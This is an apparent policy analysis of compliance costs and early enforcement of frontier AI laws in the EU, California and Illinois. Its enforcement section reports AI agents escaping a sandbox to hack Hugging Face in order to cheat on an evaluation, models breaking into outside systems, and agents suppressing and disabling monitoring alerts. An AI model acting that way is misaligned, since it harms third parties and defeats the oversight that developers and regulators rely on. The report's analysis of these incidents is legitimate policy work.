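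The Future Society estimates that a one-month external evaluation costs about €92,000. This pays for ten days of outside experts at $3,000 a day, the developer's own staff who help them, and a flat €30,000 for everything else. The largest models need three months of testing, which costs about €216,000. The Future Society assumed that 90% of these models would fail the first time and need a second evaluation, so the average is 1.9 evaluations per model, at a total cost of about €410,000.

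The percentages depend on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full price of the hardware, about €1.9 billion for a 10²⁶ model, although a developer can reuse the chips. If that price were split across four models, compliance costs for a 10²⁶ model would rise from 0.07% to 0.26% of investment. That is still tiny, so the memo's main conclusion holds for the costs it counted.

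The Future Society wanted strict rules, and its memo recommends tougher requirements than the negotiators were considering, so it had a reason to find low costs. However, it chose high figures for much of what it counted, such as San Francisco salaries, which it put at two to three times European ones. The costs it left out are a bigger problem than the figures it used.

Some of the memo's assumptions are also out of date. It left out the cost of the security goal and the incident reporting that the Code of Practice later added. In 2023 no company had trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and it seemed reasonable to assume that models trained with more compute would need longer tests. Training compute has since turned out to predict capability only weakly, so a newer model may need more testing than the memo allowed for. The total cost also depends on how many models a developer releases. At the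 memo's highest rate, a developer that released ten models a year would pay about €10.5 million for evaluations.

Other costs may fall. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that software will have to take over the checks that compliance staff now do by hand. They set out design goals for such software but don't present a working system.

### Where the 17% and €400,000 figures came from

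The Future Society took its €360,000 cost figure for documentation and quality management from research done for the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment. Two of the most repeated figures about the AI Act come from the same research.

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimates the cost of complying with the planned rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It starts from an average system that costs €170,000 to develop. For each of five requirements, it lists the tasks involved, estimates how many minutes each would take and values that time at €32 an hour. It then adds the cost of purchases and extra staff.

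| Requirement | Yearly cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| **Total** | **€29,277** |

The total cost is €29,277, or 17.22% of €170,000. This includes €10,977 for 343 hours of work and €18,300 for data, security testing and a fifth of a full-time post. It excludes fees for outside lawyers and consultants.

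The 17% applies only to a company that meets none of the requirements already, because Renda and colleagues calculated it before deducting anything for existing practice. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a response by CEPS, the think tank that led the study, states this condition. With the deduction, the average cost in 2025 falls to €18,629, or 11%.

The deduction is rough, because Renda and colleagues had no survey of what companies already did. They ranked industries by how intensively they use data and assumed that the highest-ranked, information technology, already did half the required work. That would make the figure 8.6% for a technology company. The other industries started with smaller deductions and partly caught up by 2025.

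The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, calculated that it would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS thought the Center had probably applied the 17% to all European spending on AI. The study's figures support this, since its upper estimates for all AI systems, with no deduction, add up to €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025. But Renda and colleagues expected only 10% of systems to count as high-risk. With that assumption and the deduction, their upper estimate for 2025 was €726 million, compared with the Center's €10.9 billion.

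The €400,000 figure is easier to defend. It comes from Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who estimated costs for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system (documented procedures for making and checking products). Setting up a system and getting one product certified would cost €193,000 to €330,050, and maintaining the system would cost another €71,400 a year. CEPS objected that the Center had probably just added the two highest numbers. But Renda and colleagues also add the setup and maintenance costs, for a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450.

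The underlying dispute was about the baseline. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left out the cost of a quality management system because most companies that make AI systems already had one, and said that including it would be "misleading." Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, told Tech Monitor that this only strengthened the case that the Act favored established companies over newcomers. The Commission's baseline suits an estimate of the average cost, but Mueller's fits a start-up with no such system. Renda and colleagues expected even companies that had a system to pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and certify a product, so leaving the cost out entirely understated their costs.

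Some papers still quote both figures without their conditions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) states that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 and add as much as 17% to development costs, and Marino and Lane repeat both numbers. "As much as" is fair for a company that starts from nothing, but neither paper mentions that the numbers describe such a company.

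The 17% figure is especially misleading for a frontier developer, because the cost of documenting a model doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of training it. The Future Society put the investment behind OpenAI's GPT-4 at €457 million, 17% of which would be €78 million, but it estimated the model's compliance cost at about €1 million.

The cost of a quality management system, by contrast, grows with the size of the company. Renda and colleagues used a formula for firms with up to 100 employees in which about half of the initial cost is fixed and the rest rises with the number of staff. Applying it to a developer with 3,000 employees gives about €5 million, far more than the €330,000 The Future Society used. Neither the formula nor Cobbaert's original figure was meant for companies of that size.

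### Official estimates in the United States

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations or own very large computing clusters. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the Department estimated that the reports would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds. Each company would spend about 333 hours if there were 15, or 1,000 if there were five. The Department gave no dollar figure, but even at The Future Society's top salary, about €218 an hour, all 5,000 hours would cost only €1.1 million.

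A company would have to explain how it protected its model weights and give the results of its safety tests, but the estimate of 5,000 hours covers only the reporting, not the protection or testing. The estimate was also low partly because the Department had already surveyed companies in January 2024, and those that had answered in full would need to report only what had changed.

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three industry groups told the Department that 5,000 hours was far too low. It also quotes an estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year. The estimate came from the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, who had no obvious knowledge of what a frontier developer would have to report.

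The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated much larger costs for a different set of rules, which require some businesses to audit their cybersecurity, assess privacy risks, and let people opt out of automated decisions about things like housing and jobs. It initially expected 52,326 businesses to pay a total of $3.5 billion in the first year.

The automated-decision rules accounted for $835 million of this. The state's economists assumed that each affected business would need 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, or about $22,000 to $33,000. They based the hours on their understanding of how far the new rules went beyond existing ones, and on what industry experts had told them about the other duties. They didn't know how many businesses the automated-decision rules would affect, so they averaged scenarios of 25%, 50% and 100%.

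CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) cites a report alleging that California's privacy regulator understated the costs of its proposed rules. The regulator then narrowed the rules, which lowered the official estimate. It expected the changes to cut the cost of the automated-decision rules by 83% and the first-year cost of the whole package by 64%, according to the National Law Review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the ten-year total fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion.

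The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* for the final package puts a typical business's initial cost at $6,058 to $65,312 and its yearly cost at $20,431. These averages cover businesses from retailers to law firms, so they are little help in estimating a frontier developer's costs. Estimates from different dates can also cover different duties. The total halved because the agency dropped some duties, so the 2024 figure is for a rule that California didn't adopt.

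### Asking chatbots

Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suspected that the official hours were too low and asked three chatbots for estimates. Each was told to answer as a compliance officer at a company subject to the new rules. The table gives the hours for the first year.

| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
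| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Commerce Department reports | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart takes the results as a sign that governments systematically underestimate these costs. The table supports this only in part, since ChatGPT's range for automated decisions is mostly below the official one and its figure for the Commerce rule is also lower. The highest chatbot estimate for that rule is four times the lowest. The official figure of 333 hours is also a poor basis for comparison, because it is 5,000 hours divided by the largest number of companies the Department thought possible.

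The bigger problem is that the chatbots had no relevant data. Both sets of rules were still proposals, so no company had recorded how long it took to comply. The chatbots probably drew on general writing about compliance, including complaints from industry and marketing by consultants. They also learned from much of the same text, so agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement between two companies that kept timesheets.

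Rinehart took the idea from a study that used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. Its researchers had interviewed those people and could check the simulated answers against their real ones. Rinehart had no interviews with compliance officers and no real hours to check the estimates against, though he does call them "heroic" and offers them as a "gut check." A chatbot might be more useful for listing the tasks a rule requires, which a company could then time.

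### Specialists and security

Rinehart's check on wages is more convincing than the chatbot experiment. California's economists priced risk assessments at $56.40 an hour, but a website that collects contractors' rates listed cybersecurity consultants at $148 and the programming work at $395, more than four times the official rate for that work. Small businesses that have to hire outsiders could pay several times the official estimate even if its count of hours is right.

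Most European experts at a workshop for the 2021 study similarly thought €32 an hour was too low for AI staff. At The Future Society's top salary, the 343 hours behind the 17% figure would cost about €75,000 instead of €11,000.

Even an accurate salary estimate doesn't account for how scarce experts are. A developer that needs another expert in biological weapons testing may have to hire one from a competitor, leaving the competitor with a vacancy. It could also reassign its own staff. If it moved five researchers from voluntary safety research to legally required tests, its payroll would stay the same and its accounts would show no added cost, but it would lose the research those five had been doing.

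The cost of securing model weights is harder to estimate. A rough comparison is the Pentagon's initial estimate of $21.1 million for a larger contractor at its strictest cybersecurity level. When past forecasts covered new kinds of requirements, actual costs ranged from half the estimate to five times as much. Applying that range gives an initial cost of about $10 million to $105 million.

The comparison is loose because defense contractors mostly protect documents, while an AI developer has to protect files that run on thousands of chips and serve customers around the clock. Part of the cost would also exist without the rule, since model weights are among a developer's most valuable assets and it would guard them anyway. The Code of Practice might add almost nothing to a careful company's costs.

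Tighter security also slows people down. If new access controls took up 15 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day for each of 2,000 technical employees earning €425,000 a year, the lost time would be worth about €28 million a year. That loss would not appear on any invoice, but it would be twenty times The Future Society's highest estimate for a model.

### Delayed release

Renda and colleagues acknowledged that companies would lose money while waiting for certification, but they didn't estimate how much. For a large frontier developer, the delay could cost more than all other compliance expenses.

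According to its November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, or nearly $190 million a day. If, for illustration, a new model added 5% to revenue, a 30-day delay would defer about $280 million. At that rate, a delay of about four hours would defer revenue equal to The Future Society's entire estimate of €1.4 million for a 10²⁶ model.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 5%:

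| Revenue added by the new model | 5-day delay | 30-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9 million | $57 million | $170 million |
| 5% | $47 million | $283 million | $850 million |
| 20% | $189 million | $1.1 billion | $3.4 billion |

These figures are for sales, so the lost profit would be smaller. If serving the extra demand costs half of what customers pay, the 30-day delay at 5% would cost about $140 million in profit. Some of the revenue may also be delayed rather than lost. A model that sells for a year after its release earns about the same whether it comes out in March or April, but if its successor arrives on a fixed date, the delay costs the developer a month of sales. Frontier developers replace their models quickly, so much of the delayed revenue would probably never be recovered.

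A delay also costs a company more if its competitors don't share it. Some of its customers may switch to a competitor's newer model and not come back, whereas they would have nothing newer to switch to if every developer had to wait.

How much delay the rules cause is less clear. None of the three state laws makes a developer wait for official approval. The Code of Practice recommends twenty business days for evaluators, or about four weeks, but the testing can overlap with the developer's other preparations. If those preparations would have taken three weeks, the evaluation adds one week, worth $66 million under the 5% assumption.

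Delay matters for predicting violations because it can postpone far more revenue than the fine would take. Suppose a developer's framework promises that outsiders will finish their tests before each release, and the tests are running 30 days late. Releasing on schedule would bring in $280 million sooner, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than three hours of sales from the new model.

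European fines are large enough to matter. Four quarters like Anthropic's third would bring in $68 billion, and the maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, would then be about $2 billion. If a developer could be fined that much for breaking a similar promise, the expected penalty would exceed $280 million once the chance of paying the fine was above about one in seven.

### Computing power for safety tests

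Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its computing as "a single, fungible pool" and notes the company's statement that demand has historically exceeded capacity. A developer that uses its chips for an hour of safety testing therefore gives up whatever work they would otherwise have done in that hour.

A developer can take the computing for new safety tests from its customers or from its research on more capable models. Gan reports that, according to one frontier lab's accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs were for something other than serving paying customers. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue uses 25% of its computing to serve customers, and the tests need 0.1% of the total. Taking all of that from customers would cut their computing by 0.4%. If sales fell in proportion, the developer would lose $68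 million a quarter, although it would presumably cut its least valuable services first.

Taking the same amount of computing from research costs much less in this example. In Gan's baseline, half of a lab's computing goes to research on more capable models, and the pace of that research rises with the square root of the computing it uses. Moving 0.1% of the lab's total computing to safety tests would cut research computing by 0.2% and slow research by about 0.1%, or nine hours over a year. With the 5% assumption from the delay example, that delay would cost about $3.5 million.

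Gan's model also favors research as the source for that lab, but it compares options by how much catastrophic risk each removes for a given loss of service to customers, which is a different measure. Gan models safety research rather than legally required tests and calls the numerical results a conditional scenario, so they are better evidence for how to think about the cost than for its size.

Delay and lost computing cost more as a company's sales grow, while documents cost roughly the same at any size. If a new model added 5% to the revenue of a developer at the state threshold of $500 million a year, a 30-day delay would defer only about $2 million. The Future Society's €1.4 million figure would be nearly as large. The developer's biggest expense would probably be security, where even $10 million is 2% of its revenue.

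## What the first year of enforcement shows

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months and the EU's AI Office had held its enforcement powers under the AI Act for four. No court or regulator had publicly found a frontier developer in breach of either law. The record consists of one detailed allegation under SB 53, a California lawsuit under older laws and several rounds of formal questions from Brussels. This is very little evidence for testing whether cost gaps predict failure to comply, but it gives some idea of which costs get developers into trouble.

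### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to classify risks before a release. But in the model's safety report, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold and was treating it as "high" anyway.

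The framework bars OpenAI from releasing such a model without safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the company listed several, including safety training, automated monitoring and a program that gives trusted users access to advanced capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that others were missing. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so leaving out these safeguards could break the law.

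OpenAI replied that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project interpreted the cybersecurity rating alone as enough to require the safeguards.

OpenAI's reply has two weaknesses. First, the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who criticized Anthropic's compliance framework, didn't find the wording ambiguous. Second, OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

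But OpenAI had rated the model "high" as a precaution. If every cautious rating triggered the full set of legal duties, developers would have a reason to wait until they were certain before rating a model "high."

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public decision on the allegation has followed.

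### Which cost was at stake

The cost of writing documents can't explain the dispute. OpenAI had already published a framework and released a safety report with the model. If the only problem was an unclear sentence, OpenAI could have rewritten it before the release, as the Midas Project argued it should have. SB 53 would have required the company to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, perhaps a few days' work.

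Building the disputed safeguards, or holding the model back until they were ready, could have cost far more. OpenAI was trying to regain its lead in AI coding, and a delayed release can cost a large developer much more than California's maximum fine. The company later said that a different set of controls, for training and testing its models, had taken "substantial engineering work" and "meaningful compute" and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it gave no figures (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

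The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which companies seem to break commitments that conflict with shipping a model. That fits the expected-penalty model, but the group looks for broken promises and is less likely to notice the ones companies keep. OpenAI may also have honestly believed that its framework required nothing more, in which case cost did not affect the decision.

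### The agent incidents of summer 2026

On July 21, OpenAI announced that two models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation.

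Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Its testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured a test environment and given Claude real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The attacks were fairly simple and relied on things like weak passwords. Meta also reported a breakout.

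None of this triggered SB 53's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. The reporting duty mostly depends on harm. Broadly, a developer must report unauthorized access to a model, or loss of control over it, that leads to injury or damage. A break-in that exposes data but hurts nobody may not have to be reported. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has given a separate reason the rules didn't apply, the law's computing threshold.

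The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A later discovery, which OpenAI reported in October, comes closer to that description. Agents the company used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California's first public summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the state received a report.

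A developer can therefore lose control of its models and still comply with the reporting rule. But it also has a separate duty to follow its own framework. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, after the Hugging Face attack, some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. The Midas Project had said in February that these same safeguards were missing. If the experts' doubts are justified, OpenAI may have broken SB 53 in an incident that it had no duty to report.

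### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued on November 16.

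Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. His office counts at least 80 incidents, some involving government databases with health information, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The office also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published.

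The suit relies on public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. News accounts describe no claim under SB 53. Bonta may have chosen the older laws partly for their remedies. He wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

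Suppose a hypothetical developer expects to gain $50 million by skipping a safeguard. Even if a fine were certain, SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one violation would leave the developer $49 million ahead. If it instead faced an even chance of losing the whole gain, it would be $25 million ahead on average. Skipping the safeguard would still pay, but a modest loss of customers might then change the decision. An assessor who compared OpenAI's gaps with SB 53 alone would have missed its largest known legal risk in California.

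The Federal Trade Commission is also examining several AI labs, and 15 states have jointly asked OpenAI for information, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

### OpenAI's request for a tougher law

In August, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The company began supporting SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

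The attack may have changed the company's view of the danger. OpenAI had paused some of its own work around that time, including, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on its latest models. Calvin mocked parts of the announcement but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

The other reading is that OpenAI wants to burden its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company called AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff and monitoring would be hardest on smaller developers and could create a regulatory "moat" around established ones. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules a year earlier, writing of compliance costs: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

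New monitoring rules with SB 53's revenue threshold would spare start-ups but still affect large rivals. OpenAI had already begun paying for stronger controls, so a rule requiring them would add less to its costs than to those of a large competitor without them. This makes the request cheap for OpenAI whatever its motive, and Kimura himself thinks both readings can be true. A promise from OpenAI to monitor its models during training without a law would be better evidence of concern for safety, but the company had not said whether it would do so.

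In September, California's governor signed two other AI safety bills. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, they set up a framework for independent audits and a state registry of AI auditors, which is not what OpenAI had asked for.

### The EU's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but the earlier date is more likely because August 29 was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI providers.

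Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can face the AI Act's maximum fine for model providers.

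Publishing a summary may cost a company more than writing it, because the summary can help copyright holders find out whether the company used their work and enforce their rights. An estimate of staff hours wouldn't include that later cost. This may explain why summaries are missing even though they are cheap to write and documents in general seem to cause little trouble.

The AI Office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The companies replied on November 24. Unnamed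 sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both in December or January, but the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only the requests.

Any case will have to address the AI Act's research exemption. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the incidents could fall outside the European rules as well as SB 53's reporting duty.

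OpenAI and Anthropic signed the full Code of Practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta refused to sign it and that xAI, which the article lists as X, signed only the safety and security chapter. No publicly known enforcement step under the AI Act names Meta or xAI. That is weak evidence that declining to sign the full code is safe, because the Commission has not identified most of the companies it questioned.

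The EU is investigating X over sexualized images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, but under the Digital Services Act, a separate law for online platforms. That law also relies on companies to assess their own risks. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok.

The chance of a European fine is hard to estimate. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It faces political pressure. When the EU fined Google €890 million under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price."

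### Vague promises and missing checks

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, is the fullest study of how to carry out SB 53. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and the government checks their claims. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape California's policy for years. They also think the state needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

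The report's contributors know the subject well, but some now work for organizations with a stake in it. One writer has joined the California agency that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that SB 53 contains no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the attorney general to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates SB 53's accountability provisions as "vague," partly because the law doesn't require an independent audit.

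To settle the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, California would have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant and, if OpenAI's reading is right, whether the model had long-range autonomy. A more detailed framework would have made the first question easier to answer. Judging the model's autonomy requires access to the model and a good test, and OpenAI admits it doesn't have a definitive one. Clearer frameworks would settle some disputes, but others will need outside evaluators and better science.

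Europe has a similar problem. In an open letter described by Uuk, researchers and civil-society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about computing and test results.

### No confirmed violations, and few companies

There are no publicly confirmed violations of SB 53 or of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. With so few companies covered, this is weak evidence about how common violations are. Suppose SB 53's main duties apply to five developers and each has a 45% chance of breaking the law in the first year. The chance that all five comply is 0.55⁵, or about 5%, so a clean record would barely rule out a violation rate of 45% at the usual 5% significance level. If outsiders discover only half of all violations, the true rate could be as high as 90%.

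Confirmed violations would not quickly show whether gaps predict failure either, because a ranking could match the first few by chance. If one of five companies broke the law, a random ranking would put that company first one time in five. If two did, it would put them in the top two places one time in ten.

So far, the companies under the most scrutiny are OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the two highest scores for their written frameworks. Both could now face formal EU proceedings. They disclosed their own incidents, so this doesn't show that better frameworks lead to worse conduct.

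## A worked assessment for the Illinois audit requirement

No frontier developer has yet had the kind of audit that Illinois will require from 2028, so nobody can look up what one costs or how long it takes. An assessor can estimate both by breaking the requirement into parts. Suppose the assessor starts on January 1, 2027, and wants to know whether a developer will have a finished audit report by the end of 2028.

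That finishing date is an assumption, because the Illinois General Assembly set no date for completing the audit. It required large developers to "annually retain" an auditor from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they become large, whichever is later.

### What the auditor must check

The audit covers section 10 of the Act, so the auditor has to find out whether the developer:

- published a framework on all ten required topics, and follows it
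- reviewed the framework within the past year, and published and explained any material change on time
- published its transparency reports
- sent the state its summaries of internal-use risk on schedule
- made no materially false or misleading statements about its risks or its compliance
- redacted only what the Act allows, and kept the full versions

The auditor's report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. The Act covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection in other sections, so a developer could get a clean audit in a year when it reported an incident late.

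Readers of the Act disagree about how deep the audit goes. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls it "relatively modest," a check that a developer kept its published commitments. The law firm Cooley expects it to verify that safeguards work. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls the narrower kind a compliance review and the deeper kind an adequacy review. The statute's wording favors the narrower reading, but it also requires an assessment of internal controls, under which a demanding auditor could go further.

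### Scoring what a developer already has

A framework is hard to audit as written, so Homewood and colleagues suggest translating it into a list of controls that an auditor can check individually. For example, a promise to test every model for hacking ability before release becomes three checks: whether someone ran the test, whether they ran it on the version the company released, and whether a named person approved the results before release. A promise that the company "may" consult outside experts gives the auditor nothing to check.

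A developer should have five things in place before the auditor arrives: the list of controls, records showing that the controls worked, an internal checking team under a senior executive, secure access for outsiders to documents and staff, and a trial audit. Levi and colleagues suggest the trial audit as a way to find problems early. The assessor scores each item as present if the developer can show a working example, partial if it is incomplete, and missing if it is absent or only promised.

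An assessor can assign some of the scores from public information. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, and can talk with the researchers responsible. An assessor should give OpenAI credit for secure access. This work doesn't replace the Illinois audit, though, because the evaluators study how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, not whether the company obeys section 10.

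Auditors need more than access to documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He said auditors mainly need access to people who feel free to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. An assessor can't settle the dispute, but should ask for the written rules on what staff may tell an auditor.

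### Pricing the missing items

There are no published fees for audits of frontier developers. The best-known sum in this area is a planned investment, not a fee. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

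The assessor can instead estimate the fee from a team's working days. If five specialists each work 50 days at $3,000 a day, the rate The Future Society used for outside experts, the fee is 5 × 50 × $3,000 = $750,000. For comparison, the auditor's part of a section 404 financial-controls audit averaged about $650,000 in the SEC's 2009 survey. That similar figure is only mild support for the estimate, because financial auditors had an established method by then.

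The other prices assume $250,000 a year for each of the developer's own employees. All of the staffing levels are assumed too.

| Item | One-time cost if missing | Yearly cost if missing |
|---|---|---|
| List of controls | $0.5 million (2 staff-years) | $0.25 million (1 person) |
| Records that controls worked | $1 million (4 staff-years) | $0.5 million (2 people) |
| Internal checking team | $0.25 million (1 staff-year) | $1 million (4 people) |
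| Secure access for outsiders | $0.5 million (2 staff-years) | $0.25 million (1 person) |
| Trial audit | $0.25 million (a third of the audit fee) | – |
| Annual audit, which every developer pays for | – | $1 million ($0.75 million fee, plus 1 employee) |
| **Total** | **$2.5 million** | **$3 million** |

A score of "partial" counts as half the cost. Homewood and colleagues describe several ways to lower the cost of a review, such as appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and doing an internal review first. A review costs more when information is scattered across many teams, because it takes longer and reviewers usually charge for their time.

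### Who could do the audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that frontier AI auditing, which it defines as involving deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and they mostly tested models and seldom examined how a company makes decisions.

The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and is possible now. The paper cites METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as one of the first examples. At the next level, which takes months at least, the auditor interviews staff and repeats a sample of the company's tests. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a larger audit market, but they are also among the few people who have done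 this work.

No single kind of firm has all the skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on compliance reviews and low on AI expertise, and specialist evaluators such as METR the reverse. They suggest combining the two. Illinois allows this because an auditor can qualify through experience "employing or contracting with" technical experts, so an accounting firm could lead the audit and hire specialists.

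That moves the shortage to the specialists. CNBC describes them as "a handful" of small groups, mostly nonprofits, and nobody has published a count of people qualified to do a frontier audit. They are also busy. METR alone is doing two assessments for OpenAI and has been investigating Anthropic's incidents. The six signatories of the White House Accord need auditors too, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that those auditors have no set deadline for finishing.

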